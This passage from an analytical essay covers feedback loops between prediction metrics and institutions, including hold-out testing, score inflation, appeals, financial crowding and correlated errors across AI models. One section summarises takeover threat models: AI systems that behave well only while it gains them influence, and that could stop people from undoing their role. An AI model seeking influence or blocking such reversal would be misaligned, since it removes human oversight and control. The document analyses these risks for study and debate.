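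In a hold-out group, case managers must not see the forecast, and the case must not count towards their length-of-stay target. Even then, someone who has seen thousands of forecasts can probably guess the next one, which would make the two groups look too similar. Assigning whole facilities to one group or the other reduces this problem, provided that different staff handle each group.

Staggered rollout also works with whole sites. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) mentions a trial that introduced a model predicting emergency hospital admissions into Welsh primary care this way. During the rollout, some sites have the model and others don't, so researchers can compare them under the same conditions. Every site eventually gets the model, which makes the trial easier to accept.

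Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study a more drastic test for yes-or-no predictions, in which a coin toss decides each one. This makes the people marked "yes" and the people marked "no" alike. Comparing the two groups would prove nothing if a model had marked them, since any competent model gives different people different predictions.

One test of whether predictions influence outcomes used records from the clothing website ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random positions on the page. The test treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not detectably in the women's. When run on random samples of 100,000, the test detected the men's effect only about half the time, because clicks were rare and the effect was tiny. A small test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence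 that there is no feedback. The test also compares overall averages, so it would miss a prediction that raised the outcome for some people and lowered it equally for others.

When an institution can't randomise, it can use the method that economists applied to credit scores around 620. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán et al., 2025) adapts this method to models and thresholds that change over time. It calculates the score each patient would have received under earlier versions of the model, to compare patients from different periods. In a simulated heart-disease programme with room for 30% of patients, the threshold rose from a risk of 10% to about 18%. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24 percentage points at the final threshold, close to the true figure of 24.7. But staff must follow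 the threshold strictly for the method to work, and other practices can change at the same threshold, as the dispute over 620 illustrates.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its forecasts change the average stay by 2 days, and individual stays have a standard deviation of 10 days. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / d²

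where σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference to detect. For 5% significance, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, z₂ is 0.84. This gives 2 × 2.8² × 100 / 4, or about 392 patients per group.

Halving the difference between the groups quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. If the insurer added a day to half its forecasts and took a day off the others, and β were 0.5, the two groups' average stays would differ by one day. The insurer would need about 1,570 patients per group.

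The groups don't have to be the same size. If the insurer withheld the forecast from one patient in ten, it could detect the 2-day difference with about 218 patients in the hold-out group and 1,960 in the other. Fewer people would go without a forecast, but the trial would be almost three times as large as one with equal groups.

Assigning whole facilities requires more patients, because patients in the same facility tend to have similar stays. With 20 patients from each facility and a correlation of 0.05 between their stays, the insurer must multiply the 392 patients per group by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which gives about 765 patients, or 39 facilities, per group.

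For yes-or-no outcomes, Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the formula

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. To distinguish 50% from 60%, it gives about 190 people per group. But this is the size at which a typical result only just reaches significance, so a test that small would miss the difference about half the time. For 80% power an assessor should roughly double it.

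### What a second test revealed about school scores

Schools provide the best evidence on audit measures, because pupils often take one test that matters to their school and another that doesn't. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor American school district that was under pressure to raise its scores. The district used a commercial exam they call Test C until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

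The scores below are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for the seventh month of third grade, which is about when these pupils took the tests.

| Maths test | Median school |
|---|---|
| Test C, 1986, the district's last year with it | 4.25 |
| Test B, 1987, the district's first year with it | 3.7 |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, 1990, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

The district's figures showed a dip followed by a full recovery. On Test C, however, the schools were about four months behind their 1986 level. Teachers in 1986 had been preparing pupils for Test C, so the earlier score was probably inflated too, and the drop need not mean that pupils had become worse at maths. The 1990 comparison is more informative. After Koretz and colleagues adjusted for the tests' different norms, the median school was about six months lower on Test C than on Test B. Among pupils who took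 both, the gap was seven months.

Lack of effort on a test that didn't count is unlikely to explain a gap of six or seven months. The researchers gave another group a second version of Test B, also with nothing at stake, and the group's median maths score was 4.8, against 4.9 on the official version. The result also suggests that pupils had learned the kind of maths in Test B, in the format it used, and hadn't just memorised particular questions.

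In reading, by contrast, pupils who took both tests had the same median, 3.4, on each. An audit of one metric is therefore a poor guide to another, even in the same schools.

Similar gaps have appeared across whole states. Researchers usually check state results against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils, with few consequences for their schools. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that this meant the state's gains were "bogus".

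A reasonable objection is that pupils should be expected to improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a general one, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues about a similar dispute in Texas. If so, a gap between the tests might only reflect what schools chose to teach. Koretz and colleagues' district study partly answers this. They also wrote a test that matched Test B's content but not its format, and after they allowed for its harder questions, pupils scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading than on Test B.

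*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the most recent national comparison, leaves both explanations open. Between 2015 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years, state test scores rose by an average of 0.041 standard deviations every two years, while NAEP scores in the same states fell by 0.008. A state that looked only at its own test would typically have reported progress that NAEP scores did not show.

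But NAEP is imprecise, because it tests only a sample of pupils in each state. In those years, just 38% of the variation between states in their NAEP changes was real, and the rest was error. The state tests were biased but far more precise, so the best estimate used both. The typical error in estimating a state's true NAEP change was 0.046 standard deviations using NAEP alone, 0.087 using the raw state results, and 0.022 when reardon and colleagues combined the two statistically. An institution that finds a bias in its metric can therefore keep the metric and correct for the bias, provided it has enough audits to estimate it.

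### Is it acceptable to withhold a score?

A hold-out group leaves some people without a prediction that might have helped them. Chislett and colleagues contrast two medical models. The first, SPARRA, estimates a Scottish patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors have many other facts about the patient, and any harm from lacking the score would probably be small and slow. The second, the Epic Sepsis Model, checks hospital patients for signs of sepsis every 15 minutes. Withholding its alerts could kill someone, and Chislett and colleagues reject a hold-out group there even if patients agreed to it.

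For less urgent models, asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the results might not apply to everyone. Random selection without consent solves that problem, but patients who learn of it later may feel deceived. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at least treats neighbours alike, although care then depends on where people live.

Medical trials are usually justified by genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues point out that this can't justify a hold-out group for an established model, because withholding the score harms the group if the score helps, and nobody should be using the score if it doesn't. A comparison is therefore easiest to justify at launch, before anyone knows whether the score helps. After that, the argument has to be that a small group's loss keeps the model accurate for everyone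 else. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, prove that the total loss under this approach can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) in a population of N. At that rate, a population a thousand times larger would have a hundred times the total loss and a tenth of the loss per person.

All of these arguments assume that having a score is good for the person it describes, which is far from clear when the score is a forecast that an insurer uses to decide when to stop paying. A patient without a forecast might lose some help planning the journey home, but she might also keep her funding until she could walk. In that case, the insurer should have to justify using the forecast on everyone else.

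### When no independent measure exists

Often an outcome goes unmeasured only because nobody has paid to measure it. An insurer that never learns what happens to patients after discharge could telephone a random sample of them. With 400 answers, it could estimate the recovery rate to within about 5 percentage points, although it would have to try hard to reach the sickest patients. An employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants its model had rejected.

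A week-long system outage, or a change to the algorithm on a known date such as Zillow's, can also help test the metric. Several imperfect measures are better than one if different people control them. For nursing stays, these might include returns to hospital, successful appeals and reports from family doctors.

Testing is hardest in cases like sepsis, where the prediction strongly affects what happens and withholding it would be dangerous. The only fair test may be to compare hospitals that have the system with hospitals still waiting for it, which is possible only during the rollout. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if randomised tests would be too costly or unethical, and no other method works, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all. This seems too strict for an alarm whose benefits doctors can see directly, but reasonable for a system whose only evidence is its own accuracy.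 An institution that keeps such a system should describe the accuracy figure as agreement with its own records, not as evidence that patients recover or that borrowers are creditworthy.

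## Judging whether the loop will correct itself, persist or collapse

An assessor who finds that a metric no longer reflects its goal still can't tell whether the error will shrink, last for decades, or come to light all at once. Hardt's formula predicts where a system's forecasts will settle, but only if the feedback stays equally strong and nobody intervenes. In several of the cases so far, outside events interrupted the loop when share prices crashed, borrowers defaulted, or judges ordered insurers to pay. Forecasting how a loop will end therefore requires looking at the people and events around it.

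### Five questions about the ending

1. **Will an outside event show whether the metric was right?** A lender can't stop a bad loan from defaulting by giving it a good score. But the event also has to reach the people who use the metric. If a patient dies at home three months after an insurer stopped paying, the insurer's records may not connect the two.
2. **Does anyone gain by acting against the metric?** A trader who finds an overpriced option can sell it. An employer can hire good applicants whom its rivals' screening software rejects.
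3. **Can the people it harms appeal or leave?** Appeals produce evidence of mistakes, and customers who leave take their money with them. A patient can hardly change insurers in the middle of a nursing stay.
4. **How many institutions use the same model?** Suppose three lenders' models each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all three lenders will reject only one good applicant in a thousand, and those who lend to the others will see them repay. If the lenders share a model, all three reject the same one in ten, and nobody finds out.
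5. **Can borrowing or deadlines force everyone to act at once?** An investor who has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell when prices fall, even if she expects them to recover.

Outside evidence, profit and appeals affect how quickly people correct an error, while shared models and borrowed money affect how severe the correction is. A false metric is most likely to persist where evidence, profit and appeals are all weak. Collapse is most likely where the evidence arrives late and many institutions have already staked money on the same model.

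| | Options before 1987 | Mortgages before 2008 | House-price estimates | Rehabilitation stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside event** | A crash, but rarely | Default, often within two years | A sale, at a price the estimate may have influenced | Relapse, often missing from the records |
| **Who gains by opposing the metric** | Traders, if the error shows up quickly | Few, since a bank could lose money for years before it turned out to be right | Buyers and sellers who know the house | Almost nobody |
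| **Appeal or exit** | Sellers can charge more or stop selling | Investors can sell while others are buying | Anyone can ignore the estimate | Patients can appeal, but it may take months |
| **Shared use** | Most traders and many funds | Most banks and the rating agencies | One company, about 104 million homes | Several insurers |
| **Forced action** | Selling rules and demands for collateral | Downgrades, which can oblige many investors to sell | Little | None |
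| **Ending** | Sudden breakdown | Breakdown after years of growing error | Errors about individual homes fade | Likely to persist unless courts or regulators step in |

The criteria come largely from the cases in the table, so the table illustrates them but can't test them. The forecast for rehabilitation stays is the only case whose outcome we don't yet know. Sending thousands of patients home early doesn't set off a run, so a crash like that of 1987 is very unlikely. But several insurers have used the same tool, so a single court ruling or new regulation could affect all of them at once.

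### Do markets find errors faster?

The table suggests that a false metric may last for years without a crash in welfare offices, schools and workplaces because, unlike markets, they often have no one whose job is to find errors in it. This rule is roughly right, but it has important exceptions, both in markets and in these institutions.

Markets are slow to correct errors about rare events. Suppose a trader correctly believes that a crash happens in one year out of 20 on average. Others are selling a contract that costs $2 a year and pays $100 if there is a crash. The contract is worth $5, so she buys it and expects to gain $3 a year. But there is a 60% chance of no crash in the first ten years. In that case, she will have lost $20, and perhaps her job, while the people who sold her the contracts will have reported a profit every year.

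Chicago's option traders were in a similar position. They could make money every day by finding options whose prices differed from the formula's, but anyone who bet that the formula underestimated the risk of crashes might have waited most of a career to profit.

Outside markets, people can find errors quickly if the outcome appears soon and is hard to miss. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes how the Epic Sepsis Model failed. The model seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Nobody stood to profit from finding the error as a trader would, but patients with sepsis soon become visibly ill, so researchers could count the cases the model had missed.

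Inflated school test scores are much harder to notice without a second exam, and an employer may never find out that it rejected the wrong applicants.

Appeals could supply the missing pressure, but only if losing them is expensive. Suppose a welfare office or insurer saves C whenever it refuses a valid claim. A share *a* of the people it refuses appeal, and a share *w* of those win. When it loses an appeal, it has to pay the original claim and a penalty P. On average, wrongful refusals save it money as long as

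P < C(1 − aw) / aw

If one person in ten appeals and nine in ten of those win, aw is 0.09, so the penalty would have to be about ten times the claim to make wrongful refusals unprofitable, or over $100,000 for a claim of $10,000. With no penalty, wrongful refusals remain profitable even though the institution loses 90% of appeals. An assessor should therefore ask how many people appeal and what a lost appeal costs the institution, as well as how many appeals succeed.

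Whether an institution is in a market is therefore only a rough guide to what the loop will do. A better guide is how soon an error costs money to someone who can correct it.

### The case that metrics will come to govern institutions

All of these checks depend on people, such as traders, patients, doctors and researchers. Some writers argue that AI could weaken such checks throughout society.

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because someone has to understand why the help would lead to a good result. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano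 expects it to widen the gap between what institutions can measure and what they want.

In one of his examples, police who aim for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security may begin by doing their job better. He expects they would eventually get better results by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

Christiano thinks people would notice such problems and repair the metrics for a while. But as the system becomes more complex, the repairs become too difficult for human reasoning. People then have to leave them to a process that also works by trial and error and needs its own measurable goal. An audit meant to provide independent evidence would then have become one more metric to optimise. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because the appearance of prosperity is easy to measure.

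The same post also describes a sudden ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, which would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. In this scenario, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack then makes some automated systems fail. Their failures push other systems into conditions they weren't trained for, and people have become too dependent on the systems to recover.

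In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to go back. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees. Once they do most of the world's work, people have no alternative to them, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Voting and consumer choice help keep institutions useful to people, but in the paper's view it matters more that institutions need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position.

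nH Predict shows on a small scale what an institution's dependence on people can do. naviHealth needed case managers to apply its forecasts, and some of them later told reporters what they had seen. If software had done their jobs, the public might know very little about the tool.

Institutions can restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can corrupt one another just as easily, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades influencing both government policy and public attitudes. Using one institution to fix another can also create a new weakness. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone who has lost one. People can still buy food, but they now rely on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

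The comparison with oil states suggests, but doesn't prove, that citizens would lose their influence. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, although it was one before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. A country that already has strong institutions may be able to keep them, at least for some time.

### When people adopt the metric as their goal

Christiano and Kulveit's group mainly worry that people will lose the power to get what they want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how a metric can change what people want. Value capture happens when people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounter a simplified version of those values, often a number, and adopt it without adjusting it to their own circumstances. The simplified version then comes to dominate their decisions.

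Nguyen's main example is the law school ranking that Espeland and Sauder studied. The schools were mostly responding to incentives, but many applicants seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake. Before the ranking existed, choosing between schools with different missions led students to think about what kind of legal career they wanted. Afterwards, most tried to get into the "best" school.

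Governments did something similar with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published it with a long report explaining how crude the ranking was. Governments largely ignored the report and came to care a lot about their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

Neither example is conclusive. The evidence about law students comes from online discussions, where people who care a lot about rankings are probably overrepresented. Governments may have wanted the prestige of a high rank without changing their idea of a good life.

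Nguyen also describes a less obvious form, *application capture*, in which people still describe their goal in the old way but use the metric to judge whether they have reached it. An academic may sincerely say she values understanding, then judge an article's success by its citations. This is a serious problem for an assessor, because outside evidence only helps if someone still cares about the underlying goal. If an insurer's staff came to think of a successful recovery as one that ended on the predicted day, they might not see a patient's relapse as relevant.

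People can avoid this outcome by checking whether a metric still serves their goal. In Nguyen's example, someone starts counting steps to become healthier, checks after a few months whether she feels any better, and stops counting if she doesn't. An assessor can look for the same habit in an institution by asking when it last changed or dropped a metric because the metric conflicted with the goal.

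### The case that institutions will correct their metrics

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread the way electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because their owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and training around it. If AI takes decades to transform institutions, people will have time to find bad metrics and fix them. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor had listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and the two researchers think concern for safety is a major reason.

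They also expect mistakes to be bad for business. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. American mine owners, meatpackers and steamboat operators could once leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, until regulation made them responsible for safety. More recently, regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

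Professional judgement is another safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) points out that doctors who use AI are still subject to malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device rules. It argues that most of them know the difference between asking a chatbot for a second opinion and letting it decide.

These safeguards are real, but nH Predict came into use in a heavily regulated industry where only physicians could refuse care. Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay helps explain why these protections may not have been enough. They note that when a fault causes a vehicle to crash, investigators can usually trace it to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers immediately. The harm done by a social media recommendation algorithm is much harder to trace, and they accept that neither markets nor regulators have dealt with it well.

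Nursing stays resemble social media in this respect. When an 85-year-old falls at home, her family can't easily tell whether another week of care would have prevented it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that adoption is slow is also dated. They cite a 2024 estimate that people were using generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of US working hours. The software developers whom He and colleagues studied have since doubled their output in little more than a year, and human review did not keep up. This shows that people's work can change faster than the checks on it, but it doesn't refute what Narayanan and Kapoor say about high-stakes decisions, because changing code is different from deciding who gets medical care.

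### How each side replies

In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a long, slow decline was unlikely. He reasoned that if AI systems were mostly doing what people wanted, people would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo problems such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. If people could no longer do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the slow stage might look brief to an onlooker. But Shulman's optimistic scenario assumes that whoever controls the AI wants to fix the problem, and a company that profits from the clicks may not.

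The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* considers only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describes a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He draws on Merton to argue that people act on what they expect from AI, and may turn against it before the worst happens. A widely believed prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

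This is a good point, though it somewhat overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but they expect AI to make them less effective, because a strike has little force if the employer no longer needs the strikers. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a conflict, but not to expect people to win it.

The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the organisation loses out to a less careful competitor. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost the same competitive pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor put their hopes in other controls, such as audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs.

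Those controls need competent governments. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a later essay mainly about misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking" and that its efforts to prepare for AI risks have been underwhelming. They think the answer is to improve government, so their argument is partly a recommendation, which institutions may not follow.

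### Observations that would separate the two views

Slow adoption in the early years can't settle the dispute, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect the change to begin gradually. The following observations would be more informative.

| What to observe | If institutions are correcting metrics | If metrics are coming to govern institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the discovery of a fault and its repair | Stays the same or gets shorter | Gets longer as AI does more of the work |
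| Who checks the metric | People with independent evidence | AI systems that are judged by another metric |
| Decisions by staff to override the system | Lead to changes in the system | Become rare, although independent tests still find errors |
| Harm that is hard to trace | Someone pays to measure it, and the institution responds | It goes unmeasured, or the findings change nothing |
| Public opposition | Changes what institutions do | Changes only what they announce |

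Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money the systems spend without supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor propose tracking how intensively people use AI, whether it helps workers or replaces them, and how much these vary by task. These measures are useful, but a high figure would be compatible with either side's view. For example, an AI system could make most of a company's decisions while people with good evidence audited it and corrected its mistakes.

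The time an institution takes to repair a faulty metric is a more direct test, and an assessor can start measuring it now. The institution can list the metrics it has changed or dropped in the past ten years, with the date someone first showed each was faulty and the date the institution acted. It should also list known faults it has not repaired, since a list of repairs alone would make it look more responsive than it is.

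## Watching for early signs of breakdown

An institution that repairs its metrics slowly needs warning before one fails. Researchers have looked for warning signs mainly in financial markets, where breakdowns can be dated and measured in prices. They have found several, but each has either given a false alarm or missed a breakdown.

Early signs of breakdown are hard to watch for partly because breakdowns are rare. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) cites a count in which a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90% of crisis years and only 10% of quiet years. Over 430 years, it would sound in 9 of the 10 crisis years and 42 of the 420 quiet ones, so only 9 of its 51 alarms (18%) would be genuine.

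That is a poor reason to switch a system off, but it may justify an investigation. A $20,000 investigation pays for itself on average if acting on a genuine warning saves more than about $113,000.

### A growing gap between the metric and independent measures

The most direct sign of breakdown is a widening gap between the metric and an independent measure of the same cases. It means that the metric is becoming a less accurate measure of the goal, perhaps while the institution relies on it more. A constant gap is less worrying because the institution can correct for it.

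If the final outcome takes years, an assessor also needs an earlier one, such as payments missed in the first six months of a loan. In subprime lending, an analyst could have seen by the end of 2006 that loans made in 2004 had defaulted at more than twice the rate Rajan and colleagues' model predicted. But the full two-year record for loans made in 2005 was not available until the end of 2007, when the crisis had already begun.

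Small samples also delay the warning. Suppose an insurer telephones 400 former patients each quarter, and about half have recovered. Two quarterly results must differ by about 7 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If the true recovery rate falls by 2 points a quarter, the insurer will typically take about a year to notice. A gap can also widen because the economy has changed, as Kiefer and Mayock found with mortgages, but the institution would want to know about that too.

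Many financial firms already watch their models for *drift*, a gradual loss of fit. *The end of theory?* (Svetlova and Arnoldi, 2026) draws on 22 interviews with people in the industry. One interviewee said that AI models can drift very quickly and that it is often hard to step in early enough.

The usual tests can also miss the problem. The interviewees use one called the population stability index, which compares the spread of scores or other data today with the spread when the firm built the model. When the lenders in the earlier example stopped interviewing applicants, the default rate more than tripled, but the index would have stayed at zero because every applicant still had the same credit score.

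### Fewer overrides and more successful appeals

When staff override a system, they prevent some of its mistakes from doing harm. If overrides become rare, either the system has improved or staff have stopped objecting, and appeals can help show which.

Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions a year with a model's help. In the first year, staff override the model 100 times, and 20 of 50 appeals succeed. Two years later, staff override it only 20 times, and 48 of 60 appeals succeed. If the model had improved, we would expect fewer successful appeals. Staff are probably letting through mistakes instead, which outsiders still catch, and these may accumulate until a court or a newspaper looks into them.

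Patients often won appeals against nH Predict denials, but figures on how often staff overrode the tool don't seem to be public. There also seems to be no documented breakdown in which someone had tracked both the appeal success rate and the override rate beforehand, so the case for this sign rests on reasoning.

The success rate of appeals can mislead, because it depends on who appeals. Suppose 30 people with strong cases and 30 with weak ones appeal, and only the strong cases win, so half of the appeals succeed. If a longer form then puts off 20 of the people with weak cases, the success rate rises to 75%, even though the decisions are no worse. An independent reviewer can avoid this problem by reassessing a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

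Staff also have to understand a system well enough to disagree with it. Svetlova and Arnoldi cite a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 34% of financial firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it only partly. At a firm that only partly understands its AI, a low override rate is weak evidence that the model is right.

### Many actors with similar positions

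In August 2007 a group of hedge funds that relied on similar models suffered record losses in the same week. Most were *market-neutral* funds, which buy some shares and sell an equal value of others short, so that moves in the whole market should have little effect on them. The S&P 500 rose on the first two days of heavy losses.

Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this type. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in the expectation that both will partly reverse. The table shows its returns without borrowing and with the amount of borrowing Khandani and Lo thought realistic.

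| Date in 2007 | No borrowing (2 to 1) | Realistic borrowing (8 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The ratios compare all positions, both bought and sold short, with the fund's own money, so a fund with no borrowing has a ratio of 2 to 1.

Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund sold its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage securities. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then reduced their own positions, which moved prices further. The rebound on 10 August supports this explanation, since prices probably wouldn't have recovered if the sellers had been acting on real news about the companies. Funds that had already sold missed much of the recovery. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation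 moves, several days in a row". As with the 10⁻¹⁶⁰ probability for the 1987 crash, a flawed model is a more likely explanation for that figure than bad luck.

The crowding had been building for years. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money went into the same opportunities. A fund would have needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 in 2007 to earn as much as in 1998. The strategy had hardly suffered when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management got into trouble in August 1998.

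An assessor would have struggled to turn this into a well-timed alarm. These are the ratios a fund would have needed each year.

| 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

An alarm set at 5 to 1 would have sounded in 2003, four years early, and stopped in 2004. A rule requiring two clear rises in a row would have given a well-timed warning at the end of 2006, but such a rule is easy to find in hindsight. The ratios also come from a simulation, and actual funds may have borrowed more or less.

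In their follow-up paper, also called *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to find more specific signs that appeared a few weeks before the losses. From late July, five measures that funds commonly use to choose shares explained an unusually large part of the differences in trading volume between companies. By 26 July, a $5,000 trade moved a price as far as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July.

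Someone watching these figures might have had about ten days' warning. But unusual trading can have an ordinary explanation, such as the very heavy volume on 22 June, when funds were adjusting to a scheduled change in some share indexes. Khandani and Lo also stress that all their evidence is indirect. In 2007 they believed that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they suspected that even the funds involved had not realised how crowded the strategy was. A single fund could see its own returns falling, but not how many others held the same shares.

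### When AI models make the same mistakes

Institutions that use AI may be exposed to one another's mistakes in the way that hedge funds holding the same shares are, because their models may make the same errors. If so, consulting a second model will not help much. Unlike hedge funds' positions, these shared errors are fairly easy to measure, because anyone with access to the models can ask them the same questions and compare their answers.

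*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The result was much the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

A standard formula shows what this does to the value of a second opinion. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

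n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this is about 1.2. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, it is about 2.1. Adding more models hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.3.

Having models vote doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could have known which one.

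*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. An institution that upgrades to a more accurate model could therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger proportion of its remaining mistakes could be ones that other institutions also make.

Models sometimes give the same wrong answer only because a question is misleading, so an assessor needs a baseline for how often this should happen. For any two models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates the baseline from their error rates and how often the other tested models' wrong answers match. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for the two models. The paper then compares how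 often these pairs contain the same wrong answer with the baseline.

Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4% of pairs of answers, and at least one would be wrong in 36%. Both would therefore be wrong in a ninth of the cases where at least one was. If the other models' wrong answers match 60% of the time, we would expect these two models to give the same wrong answer in 60% of that ninth, or about 7% of those cases. A rate of 15% would suggest that the two models share a weakness.

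These studies used test questions, and some tested models that developers have since replaced. They show that models share errors, but no one has yet traced the breakdown of an institution's metric to shared errors. An assessor should repeat the comparison on the institution's own cases.

### How AI investors behave in a run

Two models that share their errors may still act differently under pressure. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested this by having AI systems play investors in a simulated mutual fund. Each investor could withdraw early or stay. Early withdrawals hurt those who stayed, so each investor's decision depended partly on what it expected the others to do.

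Some of the investors were simple programs that learned by trial and error (Q-learning). They coordinated well, but when the fund had a small chance of default, they withdrew too often, even when the fund was healthy. The researchers call this the "hot stove effect". After a rare default, a program keeps withdrawing, so it never gets the good outcomes that would correct its estimate.

The risk of default had little effect on language models, because they calculated the average return. But when the best choice depended on what the others did, models with identical instructions predicted different behaviour from the others, and only some withdrew from the fund. They became more consistent when each received slightly different private information about the fund.

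To judge the danger of a run, an assessor could give copies of the firms' systems the same simulated shock and see how many try to leave. The assessor can't judge this danger by counting how many firms use the same model. The test results would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

### Rising prices for protection

When people pay more to insure against something a model treats as nearly impossible, they may know of a risk the model leaves out. In the stock market, for example, they can buy put options that pay out only after a large fall.

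The crash of October 1987 followed so little economic news that the economist David Bates wondered whether the market had crashed because people expected it to. In *The Crash of '87*, Bates (1991) looked for signs of this expectation in the prices of options on S&P 500 futures. Puts that protected against a large fall had become unusually expensive during the year before the crash. He also fitted a model in which the index could jump, and the option prices from October 1986 to August 1987 implied that traders expected a crash. But neither method showed strong fear of a crash in the two months before it happened.

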